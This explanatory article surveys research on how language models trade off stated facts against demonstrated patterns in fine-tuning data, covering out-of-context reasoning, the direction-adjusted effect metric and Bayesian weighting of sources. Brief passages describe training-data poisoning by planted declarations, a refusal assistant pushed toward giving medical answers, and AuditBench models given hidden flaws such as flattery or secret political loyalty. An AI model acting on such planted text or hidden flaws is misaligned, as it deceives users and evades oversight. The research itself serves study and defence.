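# How language models resolve conflicts between stated facts and statistical patterns in fine-tuning data

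## Stated facts and demonstrations in training data

Large language models learn both from facts stated outright in their training text and from patterns across many examples. A model trained on enough weather reports or replies to customers, for instance, picks up regularities that no single passage mentions. The stated facts and the regularities usually agree, but since about 2023 researchers have run experiments to find out which of them a model's output follows when they conflict.

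In *Tell, Don't Show*, the central study of such conflicts, Meinke and Evans (2023) give the example of a model prompted to write a BBC weather report for London in 2050. The training data contain many BBC reports from 2023, and the model could reproduce the average and spread of their temperatures. The data also contain scientific papers from 2023, with sentences such as "global temperatures will increase by 1°C by 2050". Although those sentences look nothing like a weather report, the model could use them to write one that keeps the BBC's format but has warmer days. Meinke and Evans did not test the London case, which would be awkward because one degree is small compared with day-to-day variation. They instead built smaller tasks in which they could control both the statements and the examples.

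### One objective for both kinds of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. In training the text already exists, so a program can check how much probability the model gave to the token that really came next. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ the penalty, which practitioners call the loss, is

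loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where p(x₂ | x₁) stands for the probability of the second token given the first. With natural logarithms, a token that got a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and a token that got 0.01 adds about 4.6. After each batch of text the training program nudges the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that fix its output, in the direction that makes the loss smaller.

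Pretraining applies this procedure to a huge mixed collection of web pages, books, papers and code. It yields a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. Developers then fine-tune the base model: they train it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, for example conversations in which an assistant answers questions helpfully. Much fine-tuning keeps the same loss. (Reinforcement learning, which often follows, rewards whole outputs that score well instead.)

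Fine-tuning trains a model on stated facts and demonstrations in the same way, and the loss does not distinguish between them. In one experiment, Meinke and Evans fine-tuned models to write short profiles of teachers. A demonstration is a training example that shows the output to imitate, such as the prompt "Teacher from Luxembourg:" paired with a completion that begins "Male, Jean-Pierre Fournier, 42". A statement, or description, has an empty prompt and a completion saying that a certain country has almost no male teachers. The fine-tuning set contains both.

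Demonstrations bear more directly on the behaviour under test than stated facts do. Training on the Luxembourg profile raises the probability of "Male" after a prompt of the same form. Training on the sentence about scarce male teachers raises the probability of that sentence, and a model could reach a very low loss on it without changing any of the profiles it generates. If the profiles do change, the model has generalised from one kind of text to another, which the training procedure doesn't require.

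Researchers describe the two kinds of content with older terms, "declarative" and "procedural". Declarative knowledge is knowing that something is so, and procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made this distinction in the 1940s to argue that a skill is more than knowing truths about how to perform it. The psychologist John Anderson built it into ACT\*, his 1983 theory of cognition, in which declarative knowledge consists of stored propositions and procedural knowledge consists of if-then rules that people compile from them through practice. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment reasoning, draws on Anderson to conclude that models trained on text cannot reliably acquire procedures, because text is a declarative medium and offers no practice. That conclusion seems too quick, since text is full of worked examples, and predicting them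 token by token is at least a little like practice. Work on language models uses the terms in a simpler sense, with "declarative" for what is stated in the training data and "procedural" for what is demonstrated there.

### Facts in the prompt and facts met only in training

A model can also get a fact from its prompt. The prompt and the text the model has written so far make up its context window, all of which the model can consult at every step. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that learning from the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. A fact from training, by contrast, is stored only as a change in the parameters, and the model has to use it without the text in view.

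Models can use stated facts much better when the facts are in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and a set of sentences about invented celebrities. For the celebrities under test, each sentence gave the name before the description, such as the title of a film the person had directed. The test gave the description and asked for the name. Accuracy was close to perfect with the whole training set in the prompt, but close to zero after fine-tuning on the same set, because the model kept choosing names that had appeared at the end of a training sentence. Much of this failure comes from the reversed order, but fine-tuning does not always fail on reversals. When the facts belonged to a larger consistent body of made-up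 knowledge, fine-tuning alone gave better than chance results. Lampinen and colleagues also closed most of the gap by having a model write out inferences from the data and adding these to the fine-tuning set.

Models can also fail at plain recall when a prompt is worded differently from the training data. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught small models, mostly of 410 million parameters, the capitals of invented countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." Afterwards the models completed "The capital of X is" correctly for nearly every country. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:" instead, a model that had only ever seen the original wording got 0.0% right. A model that had earlier seen other countries' capitals in five different phrasings got 97.7%, although its training on the new facts was identical. Four times as much training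 on the new facts did not help the model that failed. So when a statement appears to have had no effect, the model may have learned the fact but be unable to retrieve it from that prompt, at least at this size.

*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines out-of-context reasoning as a model reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window. For example, a model might be asked who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born and told to answer immediately. To work out the answer, Camilo José Cela, the model needs her birth year, 1989, and that year's laureate, but it writes down neither step. Researchers call this a two-hop question. If the model first writes "Taylor Swift was born in 1989", the reasoning is in context and the case no longer counts. Evans concedes that one often cannot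 be sure whether a model reasoned or remembered, and that the best option is to choose questions whose answers it is unlikely to have memorised.

The reasoning can also be inductive. In 2024 Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 only on distances between known cities and a place labelled "City 50337". The model could then identify the place as Paris and answer questions about its food. On their tasks, fine-tuning worked better than putting the same documents in the prompt, the reverse of what Lampinen and colleagues found. The advantage of the prompt evidently depends on the task, and may shrink when the model must combine many small observations to reach a conclusion.

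It is less clear whether models reason while answering, using facts they retrieve at that moment, or during training, so that they later retrieve only the conclusion. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models on relations such as a < b and b < c and tested them on a < c. The models mostly beat chance but were inconsistent across queries. The analysis suggested that most of the reasoning happened during training.

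A London forecast for 2050 that accounted for global warming would be an example of this kind of out-of-context reasoning, because the prompt mentions neither the climate nor the papers.

### Chatbots that models had only read about

Statements can compete with demonstrations only if a model can act on a statement at all. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can, using seven fictitious chatbots. Each had an animal's name and one task. Pangolin, for example, answers in German, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. The team fine-tuned base models on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of any of the seven doing its task. The test prompt then gave a chatbot's name and a question without mentioning the task, and an answer counted as correct if it was what that chatbot would have produced. The team tested each chatbot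 on 100 questions.

In the simplest version of the experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 copies of each chatbot description. It scored at most 6%, against 2% without fine-tuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. Accuracy rose to 17% when they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases of each description, which ChatGPT wrote in varied styles ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"). The paraphrases mattered, because with copies, accuracy did not rise above the baseline even when the training data included demonstrations of three other, auxiliary chatbots.

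Once the paraphrases were included, auxiliary demonstrations and larger model size both improved accuracy. With 50 demonstrations for each auxiliary chatbot and one particular wording of the test prompt, average accuracy was 10% for the smallest GPT-3 model (0.4 billion parameters), 14% and 29% for the next two, and 37% for the largest. The largest model's scores varied widely across the seven tasks.

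| Chatbot | Task in the description | Accuracy, GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Reply "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" to anything | 100% |
| Raccoon | Give the antonym of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | Give a country's calling code | 60% |
| Narwhal | Give the sentiment of the input | 10% |
| Kakapo | Extract the name from the input | 10% |
| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% |

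Quokka's task is to repeat a fixed phrase, which is closer to recall than to skill. The zero for Pangolin is more surprising, because the model could certainly write German. In a harder version of the experiment, with a different prompt, GPT-3 models did answer in German most of the time. That version referred to a chatbot only by an alias, such as the company that made it, so the model had to combine information from two training documents. The best average in that version was 9%. Results that vary this much with the wording of a prompt are good evidence that the ability exists, but they don't reliably measure how strong it is.

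Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions when asked in new ways, but they were worse than larger models at acting on them. Small models also did worse when the description was in the prompt, so part of the trend with size reflects skill at the tasks themselves rather than learning from statements.

A description can change how a model responds to later training even if it hardly affects the model's ordinary answers. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning on film reviews to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had already been trained on the chatbot descriptions. The reward was up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 points for writing in German, though the prompt never mentioned German. After 500 steps, the model wrote in German 88% of the time. A control model trained without the descriptions of Pangolin never learned to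 earn the larger reward.

### What changed by 2025 and 2026

These results are from 2023, on models that were weak even by the standards of the following year. Evans now introduces the early papers as work on weaker models, worth reading for their designs and concepts. Models have since become much better at two-hop questions about real facts. Ryan Greenblatt found in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* that, with no written reasoning allowed, GPT-4 answered 9.7% correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, answered 46% correctly, and 60% when it processed meaningless filler tokens before answering.

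Those facts came from pretraining, however, where they probably appeared many times and in many phrasings. Models seem to handle facts from fine-tuning differently. Mikita Balesni and colleagues, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), found that models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts from fine-tuning, but could combine one such fact with a fact from pretraining. Greenblatt's numbers are therefore weak evidence of what a modern model does with a handful of new statements.

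The closest thing to a repeat of the chatbot experiment had mixed results. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots, two of them from the 2023 set, then tested whether it could infer a chatbot's name from its behaviour, the reverse of the original test. With German replies in its conversation history, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin, the German-speaking chatbot, at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% with no history. It did not make the same inference for the other two chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini did not make it for any of the three. The descriptions did make GPT-4o easier to train to behave like one of the others, Axolotl, which favours words that begin with a vowel. After four rounds of training on such answers, GPT-4o used as many of these words as a model without the descriptions did after seven.

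With enough text, descriptions alone can instil a behaviour in a larger model. To create models with hidden flaws for testing detection methods, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026, *AuditBench*) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents. These reported fictional evaluations in which an invented AI called PRISM-4 had shown some flaw, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. The fine-tuned model then showed the flaw whenever a prompt told it that it was PRISM-4. The researchers also instilled the same flaws by demonstration, using 3,000 example conversations for each and the same fine-tuning settings. They published behaviour rates only from after a second round of training, which added demonstrations to every model, so the rates don't isolate the effect of the documents. Other researchers have trained models on statements of a whole procedure rather than descriptions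 of a behaviour, an approach called Programming by Backprop.

In nearly all of this work, nothing in the training data contradicted the descriptions. The 2023 models learned about Pangolin only from sentences stating that it answers in German, and no training example showed it answering in English. Meinke and Evans added demonstrations whose pattern conflicted with the statements.

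## What counts as a conflict, and what an ideal learner would do

A statement in the training data can conflict directly with the demonstrations, conflict only with what they suggest about a case they don't cover, or answer a question they leave open. These three relations need separate names because a model that follows the statement does something different in each.

In a contradiction, the statement and the demonstrations are about the same case. Suppose a fine-tuning set contains ten profiles of teachers from Spain, eight of them men, along with the sentence "There are scarcely any male teachers in Spain." Either the sentence is false or the ten profiles are a very odd sample.

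In a pattern conflict, the statement contradicts what the pattern in the demonstrations would predict for a case they leave out. Meinke and Evans designed their teacher experiment this way. In one version, about 80% of the teachers in the European profiles were men, and none of the profiles came from Italy. A statement described Italy's teachers as almost all women.

In underspecification, the demonstrations fit several rules, and the statement determines which one applies. Suppose every demonstration shows a customer writing in German and an assistant replying in German. The rule could be "always reply in German" or "reply in the customer's language", and the two rules differ only when a customer writes in another language, such as French. The statement "The assistant uses whatever language the customer uses" establishes that the second rule is correct, and it is consistent with every demonstration.

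### Why the held-out case is informative

In a pattern conflict, the pattern and the statement are logically consistent. Most teachers in France, Spain and Germany can be men without the same being true in Italy, so a person could accept every profile and also the sentence about Italy. Likewise, a language model could assign high probability to all of the training text. The pattern and the statement lead to different predictions only for profiles from Italy, and the training data contain none.

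This makes a pattern conflict a better test of a statement's influence than the alternatives. In the Spanish example, the model is trained on the same prompt the test would use, so if it keeps writing male profiles, the statement may have had no influence or just less than the direct training. In the German example, nothing conflicts with the statement, so even a weak influence could determine the output. In the Italian example, the model has not been trained on the test prompt, and the pattern and the statement imply different percentages of women. Meinke and Evans expected 20% women from a model that followed only the demonstrations and roughly 90% from one that followed only the statement. The 90% is approximate because it is their reading of phrases like "almost all".

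### Other conflicts that researchers study

A common taxonomy of "knowledge conflicts" in language models, which *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) takes from a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues, separates conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory, conflicts within the prompt, and inconsistencies within the memory itself. The Italian case is closest to the third, because both sides come from training and the test prompt is only "Teacher from Italy:". But it sets a stated fact against a statistical pattern, which most research on knowledge conflicts does not study. The usual examples of inconsistency within memory set one stated fact against another.

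Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on conflicts between prompt and memory, using prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Larger models tended to favour the remembered answer more often, but the wording of the question could matter far more than size. Qwen3-14B favoured the remembered capital in 0% of cases with the question above, and in 95% when the question became "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Because wording can have such a large effect, it is hard to say in general how much a model relies on its prompt.

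Two stated facts can also compete within the training data. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining language models on text that included false versions of known facts. When false versions made up 50% to 100% of the mix, more than 55% of responses changed from the true answer to the false one. In the main training sets of *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), each mathematical problem occurs exactly twice, once with a correct solution and once with a corrupted one, so frequency can't explain any preference a model shows for the correct answer.

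Finally, demonstrations can conflict with each other inside one prompt. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) asked four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to infer a hidden rule, such as which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for, from a few worked examples. They then corrupted one example so that it followed a different rule. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58, and performance still suffered when seven of the eight examples were correct. When the corruption turned a right answer from Qwen3-4B into a wrong one in the arithmetic task, the wrong answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time.

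### What a rational learner would predict

To judge a model's response to the Italian statement, it helps to know what the right response would be. Let r be the probability that the statement is true of the profiles the learner has to predict. If it is true, the chance that the next Italian teacher is a woman is 0.9. If it is false, the learner has only the pattern to go on, and the chance is 0.2. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

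P(woman) = 0.9r + 0.2(1 − r)

| Trust in the statement, r | Calculation | Predicted share of women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 + 0.18 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 + 0.10 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 + 0.02 | 83% |

Every additional 0.1 of trust adds seven percentage points. One can also run the formula backwards: a model that writes 34% women behaves like a learner with r = (0.34 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.2. (For the GPT-3 models in the teacher experiment, the implied weights are small.)

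The formula simplifies by treating a false statement as uninformative. A writer might exaggerate a real tendency, and the true share could then be 60%. In that case the learner should replace the 0.9 with a less extreme value rather than lower r. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, apply the same weighting to task descriptions in prompts. They distinguish a description's reliability, which is the probability that it concerns the right task, from its specificity, which is how little uncertainty it leaves if it does.

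Nguyen and colleagues worked out the value of both in a regression problem, where the learner has to estimate five unknown coefficients. They measured a description's value as the number of demonstrations that would reduce the prediction error equally. A fully reliable description was worth about 6 demonstrations when vague and about 106 when a hundred times more precise. If there was a 10% chance that the description belonged to some other task, the same increase in precision raised its value only from 4.1 to 4.7. The reason is in the formula for the expected squared error before any demonstrations:

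error = d[(1 − p²)τ₀² + p²τ²]

Here d is the number of coefficients and p is the reliability. τ₀² is the variance of each coefficient when the learner has no description, and τ² is the variance when it has a relevant one. A more precise description shrinks τ² but does not change the term containing τ₀².

Demonstrations of the task help a learner judge whether the description fits. After 100 demonstrations, the precise but unreliable description was as useful as another 83.5 demonstrations. A learner can't check the held-out case this way, because the training data contain no Italian profiles. Changing the statement to "93.4% of teachers in Italy are women" should therefore barely affect the prediction of a learner who doubts the source.

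### What should determine the trust

The value of r should depend on how plausible the claim was beforehand and how good the evidence for it is. Suppose a learner expects one European country in twenty to depart from the pattern in the way the statement describes, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. Suppose also that the source would make this statement with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, which gives even odds, or r = 0.5. The statement gets only half the weight, despite the source's accuracy, because the claim was improbable beforehand. A second, equally accurate source that independently reached the same conclusion would multiply the odds by 19 again, raising r to 0.95 and the predicted share of women from 55% to 86.5%.

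In practice the learner has to estimate how accurate the source is. Meinke and Evans's statements offer little help, because they are bare sentences with no author or publication. But the learner can still check whether similar statements were true. Some of the training sets include realised statements, which are true statements about cases that the demonstrations also show. If the Spanish profiles confirm a sentence about Spain, the learner has more reason to trust a similar sentence about Italy. However, the realised statements agree with the pattern for their continent, so the learner never sees a case where a statement is right and the pattern is wrong.

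*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) reported early evidence that models can learn differences in reliability during training. Nguyen and colleagues found a clear case of this in small networks trained from scratch on the regression problem. Networks that had seen relevant descriptions 90% of the time gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88, even in a test where every description was relevant. This is sensible for a learner that cannot know the test differs from training. Researchers disagree about whether large language models come similarly close to the ideal.

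Explicit signs of authority are also evidence, although they are easy to fake. They influence models when they appear in a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 models conflicting facts from invented sources and found that most preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) found that false claims were more persuasive when they appealed to authority and less persuasive when they included "might". Fine-tuning may be different. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about false facts and found that consistency across the documents mattered more than whether they mentioned real people and institutions, fictional ones or none, which made no difference.

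Prior knowledge should also affect which claims a model accepts, and it does. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, asked models to judge claims after reading short news reports. After three identical reports, the 14-billion-parameter model phi4 accepted 90% of lies about invented people but only 24% of lies that contradicted well-known facts. However, it also accepted only 20% of legitimate updates to such facts. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, offer a more exact standard, in which a rational learner adds the evidence to its prior log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities), so the prior keeps a weight of exactly 1. When they put a proposed answer to an arithmetic problem in the prompt, the models' priors had a weight between 0.20 and 0.65, which means that by this standard the models relied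 too little on their priors.

### Why 200 paraphrases are not 200 witnesses

In a second experiment, on an assistant that refuses to give medical advice, Meinke and Evans had GPT-4 write 200 phrasings of each type of statement to help the model generalise, as paraphrases had in the chatbot experiments. The 200 sentences provide no more evidence than one, because GPT-4 reworded the statements without checking them. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) applies this standard to the sources that AI search tools cite. Two sources count as independent if they rest on separate interviews, measurements or datasets, and a paraphrase adds no evidence.

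Many real reports are neither copies nor fully independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for such cases. If the errors of k reports are normally distributed with equal variance, and any two of them have correlation ρ, the reports are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For 200 reports, a correlation of 0.1 already brings the value down to just under 10. A correlation of 0.5 brings it down to about 2, and with a correlation of 1, as for exact copies, only one report's worth of evidence remains.

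A learner can't always tell whether reports are independent or copied. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule using only the reports and their individual accuracy can give the right answer in both cases. In the earlier example, two reports that Italy is an exception justify r = 0.95 if they are independent and r = 0.5 if one copies the other. The learner reads the same words either way, so it needs information about where the reports came from.

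Models often treat copies of a report as independent confirmation, even when told that the copies share a source. Metales and colleagues tested this with lies about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the lies when it saw one report and 71% when it saw three identical reprints from different outlets. For phi4, the share rose from 21% to 90%. Adding a note that all the reports came from one wire story did not significantly change either result, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the lies when given the same note. Schuster and colleagues found that showing models a claim from one social media user twice was enough to reverse the models' preference for a government source.

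Those experiments put the reports in the prompt. During training, repetition can also help a model learn a statement, even when it adds no evidence. An ideal learner would take in a statement on one reading, whereas real models may need many phrasings before they can use a fact. If 200 paraphrases move a model's output further than 20 do, the output alone doesn't show whether the model has learned the statement better or is treating each paraphrase as independent evidence.

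### When following the pattern is reasonable

A model that stays close to the pattern may be correct. At r = 0.1, the correct prediction is 27% women, which is hard to distinguish from 20% without many generated profiles. A weight that low seems defensible for an unsourced sentence that goes against a pattern that holds across a whole continent.

Discounting a declaration is even easier to defend when someone may have planted it. Meinke and Evans speculate that an attacker could influence a model by inserting declarations into its training data, without needing to craft examples of the behaviour. In its demonstrations, their medical assistant refuses every question about the body. If a few sentences of unknown origin recommend answering questions about ears, the developer might still want the assistant to refuse. These sentences are closer to instructions than to facts, so r has to be the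 probability that they describe how the assistant is meant to behave, rather than the probability that a fact is true.

A low weight is therefore poor evidence of a reasoning failure. Stronger evidence would be a weight that stayed the same when the statements became more reliable, or that rose with the number of copies after the model had learned the content.

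## How to measure the influence of a statement

Suppose a model is trained on the teacher profiles and the statement about Italy, and 30% of the Italian teachers it then describes are women. The profiles alone suggest 20%, but the statement did not necessarily cause the ten-point difference. The model may have learned the pattern imperfectly, or it may have learned before fine-tuning that most Italian teachers are women. To isolate the statement's effect, Meinke and Evans trained another model on the same profiles without the statement and compared the two.

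### Three datasets

The researchers first choose the cases they will test and remove them from the demonstrations. They then build up to three fine-tuning sets.

| Dataset | Contents | In the teacher task |
|---|---|---|
| D | Demonstrations only | Profiles from many countries, but none from Italy |
| D+US | D plus unrealised statements, which are about the held-out cases | Also many sentences saying that Italy's teachers are almost all women |
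| D+US+RS | D+US plus realised statements, which are true of cases in the demonstrations | Also sentences about countries whose profiles the model sees |

They fine-tune a separate copy of the same model on each set, give each copy the prompt "Teacher from Italy:", and measure the probabilities of "Female" and "Male". The difference between the D+US and D models estimates the statements' effect. The third set tests whether the statements have more effect when the model has evidence that such statements are reliable.

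The D+US model also trains on more text than the D model. A control model trained on the same number of sentences about something else would have removed that difference. Meinke and Evans instead balanced the statements so that most side effects of the extra text should cancel out.

### The direction-adjusted effect

Their measure is the direction-adjusted effect, or DAE:

DAE = s × [log(p_M(y₊ | x) / p_M(y₋ | x)) − log(p_D(y₊ | x) / p_D(y₋ | x))]

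Here x is the held-out case, such as Italy, and y₊ and y₋ are the two possible answers, "Female" and "Male" in the teacher task. M is the model trained with statements (on D+US or D+US+RS), and D is the model trained without them. p_M(y₊ | x) is the probability that M answers y₊ when the prompt is about x. Each logarithm is a log-odds, which is zero when the two answers are equally likely and positive when y₊ is more likely.

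The steering sign s is +1 if the statements about x point towards y₊ and −1 if they point towards y₋. It is 0 for a case with no unrealised statements, so the case drops out. A positive DAE therefore always means the model moved in the direction of the statements.

Suppose the D model gives 20% women for Italy and the D+US model gives 30%. The log-odds rise from log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 to log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, and since s is +1, the DAE is +0.54. Now suppose the statements describe Kenya's teachers as almost all men, and the share of women falls from 80% to 72%. The log-odds fall by 0.44, but s is −1, so the DAE is +0.44.

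Log-odds are measured in nats here because the logarithms are natural. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token before it converts the scores to probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals their log-odds, so a researcher can get the log-odds from a single run of the model without generating text.

### From nats to probabilities

A DAE of d multiplies the odds of the stated answer by e^d. In the weather task, Meinke and Evans found a mean DAE of 0.34, which multiplies the odds by 1.40. If the stated answer started with a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25, its odds would rise to 0.35, which is a probability of 0.35/1.35 = 26%. The largest GPT-3 model had a DAE of 0.52 in the teacher task, which would raise a probability of 20% to about 30%.

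| DAE in nats | Starting from 1% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 1.4% | 26% | 58% |
| 0.52 | 1.7% | 30% | 63% |
| 0.58 | 1.8% | 31% | 64% |
| 3.58 | 27% | 90% | 97% |

The last row gives the DAE of a model that shifted fully from the pattern (20%) to the statement (90%) in the Italian example. An effect of 0.52 is about a seventh of that value.

Meinke and Evans equate the 0.58 nats of the refusal task with a move from a 1% to a 3% probability of answering "Sure", which looks wrong. An increase of 0.58 nats from exactly 1% gives 1.8%, and reaching exactly 3% would take 1.12 nats. Rounding may explain much of the gap, since the same increase would raise a probability just under 1.5% to 2.6%, and these round to 1% and 3%. The effect is very small either way.

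### Ruling out other explanations

Hundreds of extra sentences about teachers might make "Female" more likely for every country, regardless of their content. Meinke and Evans therefore steered in both directions within each training run. The teacher task has six held-out countries per run, two each from Europe, Africa and Asia. In each pair, the statements describe almost all teachers as women for one country and as men for the other. If the extra text raised the log-odds of "Female" by 0.3 for all six countries, three would have a DAE of +0.3 and three of −0.3, and the average would be zero.

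The balance also helps distinguish the influence of the statements from a general weakening of the pattern. Suppose the extra text pushed all European countries towards 50% women. The country with statements about women would seem to follow them, but the country with statements about men would seem to move away from its statements by the same amount. These changes cancel only in an average over all the steered countries. Meinke and Evans also report probabilities for just the countries where statement and pattern conflict. In those figures, a drift towards 50% would look like an effect of the statements.

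For each selection of countries, they made four versions of the data by swapping which country in each pair had which statements and by swapping the patterns, so that in half the versions most European teachers were women and most African teachers were men. A result would not hold across all four versions if it depended on the statements matching what the model already knew about real countries. They also picked the held-out cases at random, and ran the refusal task 20 times and the main teacher task eight times for each model.

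### Weaknesses of the measure

The DAE depends only on the start of the answer. In the refusal task, it compares the tokens "Sure" and "Sorry" immediately after the user's question. All the demonstrations begin with one of these words, which were usually the model's two most probable tokens. However, a reply that begins with "Sorry" could still give advice.

The first token can be a poor guide to the answer a chat model writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six models multiple-choice questions and compared the most probable option at the first token with the option in the written answer. For Llama-2 7B Chat, which Meinke and Evans fine-tuned for the refusal task, the two differed on 66.2% of opinion questions, largely because the model refused to answer. They also differed on 51.4% of questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test. In *Look at the Text* (2024), another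 model, Gemma 7B, scored 30.2% on MMLU by first token and 50.8% by written answer. In *My Answer is C*, the mismatch remained even when the models were instructed to start with a letter. The mismatch is probably smaller in the refusal task, which went further than an instruction by training the model on replies that all begin with "Sure" or "Sorry". In the teacher task, the first word is the answer.

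The problem may be worse if the refusal task is repeated on newer models. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that Gemma 4 31B puts nearly all its probability on one first token. When the researchers forced the model to begin with a less probable token, its final answers were correct about as often. A strong preference for one first token may therefore be a poor predictor of the rest of the answer.

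Log-odds also exaggerate changes near 0% and 100%. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 0.69 nats, the same as a move from 50% to 67%, though few users would notice the first. A case that starts near either extreme can outweigh the others in an average.

The confidence intervals assume independent data points, but some of the points are related. In the weather task, Meinke and Evans took 40 data points from 20 models, because each model had one held-out month steered towards sun and one towards rain. They acknowledge that this breaks the assumption. If the two effects from each model were always identical, there would be only 20 independent points, and the interval would widen from 0.34 ± 0.17 to about 0.34 ± 0.24, which still excludes zero. If a model instead shifts towards "Sunny" in general, one month's DAE rises and the other's falls, and the published interval is too wide. In the teacher task,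 if each random selection of countries was used for four versions of the data, the eight runs would cover only two selections.

The printed formula for the overall effect also differs from the text in how it combines the held-out cases. The formula adds them up and divides only by the number of runs, while the text describes an average over the cases. The refusal task has eight held-out cases per run, so if 0.58 were a sum, the effect per case would be only 0.07 nats, enough to raise a probability from 1% to 1.07%. The formula probably lacks a division by the number of cases, since the text and the conversions to probabilities both treat the figure as an average.

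The average DAE measures how much statements influence the model in general, not only when they conflict with a pattern. Of the six steered countries in a teacher run, only two have statements that go against their continent's pattern. Two have statements that agree with it, and the two Asian countries have no pattern, because the profiles cover only Europe and Africa. A model could therefore have a fairly high DAE even if it ignored every statement that conflicted with a pattern.

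### Sampling, recall and tests of belief

An alternative to reading the first token is to have the model write many full answers and count them. Meinke and Evans did this for a version of the teacher task in which the name comes before the gender, so the first token no longer gives the answer. They sampled 1,000 profiles per country from Llama-2 7B and used a simple program to extract the gender from each. Doing the same with GPT-3 would have cost too much.

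Sampling has its own problems. The models trained on statements sometimes recited a statement instead of writing a profile, and Meinke and Evans dropped these outputs, less than 10% of the total. They also capped probabilities at 99.9%, because the log-odds are infinite for countries where every profile had the same gender. A cap of 99.99% would have moved the log-odds for those countries 2.3 nats further from zero. Sampling is also imprecise for rare answers. With 1,000 samples from each model, an increase from 1% to 1.8% is about 0.6 nats, with a standard error of about 0.4 nats.

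Asking the model to recall the statement takes less work, but it doesn't measure the statement's influence. In the chatbot experiments of 2023, even the smallest models could recite descriptions that they rarely acted on. Recall can also fail because of the wording of the prompt, as it did in the experiments on invented capitals. Recall tests are most useful alongside a behavioural measure. If the DAE is near zero, they help to show whether the model failed to learn the statement or learned it without its behaviour changing.

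*Believe It or Not* tests more than recall, using three groups of tests to measure what it calls belief depth. The first checks whether the model uses an implanted fact in related tasks. For instance, a model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The second challenges the fact, either by telling the model that its training included something false or by having another model argue against the fact for four turns. The third uses probes, simple classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones based on the model's internal activity.

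Different tests can give conflicting results for the same model. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text asserting it. Either test alone would have given a misleading measure of the statement's influence.

The scores also exclude some answers. Another language model judges whether each answer fits the false fact or the true one, and the researchers discard the ambiguous ones. A probe may respond to something other than truth. One that separated implanted facts from real ones seemed to respond partly to how "normal" a statement was, perhaps because the synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text. These experiments include no competing demonstrations, so the model could still follow a conflicting pattern in the fine-tuning data even if a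 fact passed every test.

### Influence functions

All of these methods require researchers to decide in advance which statements to study. Influence functions instead start from an output and estimate how much each training example contributed to it, without retraining the model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) made it practical for language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

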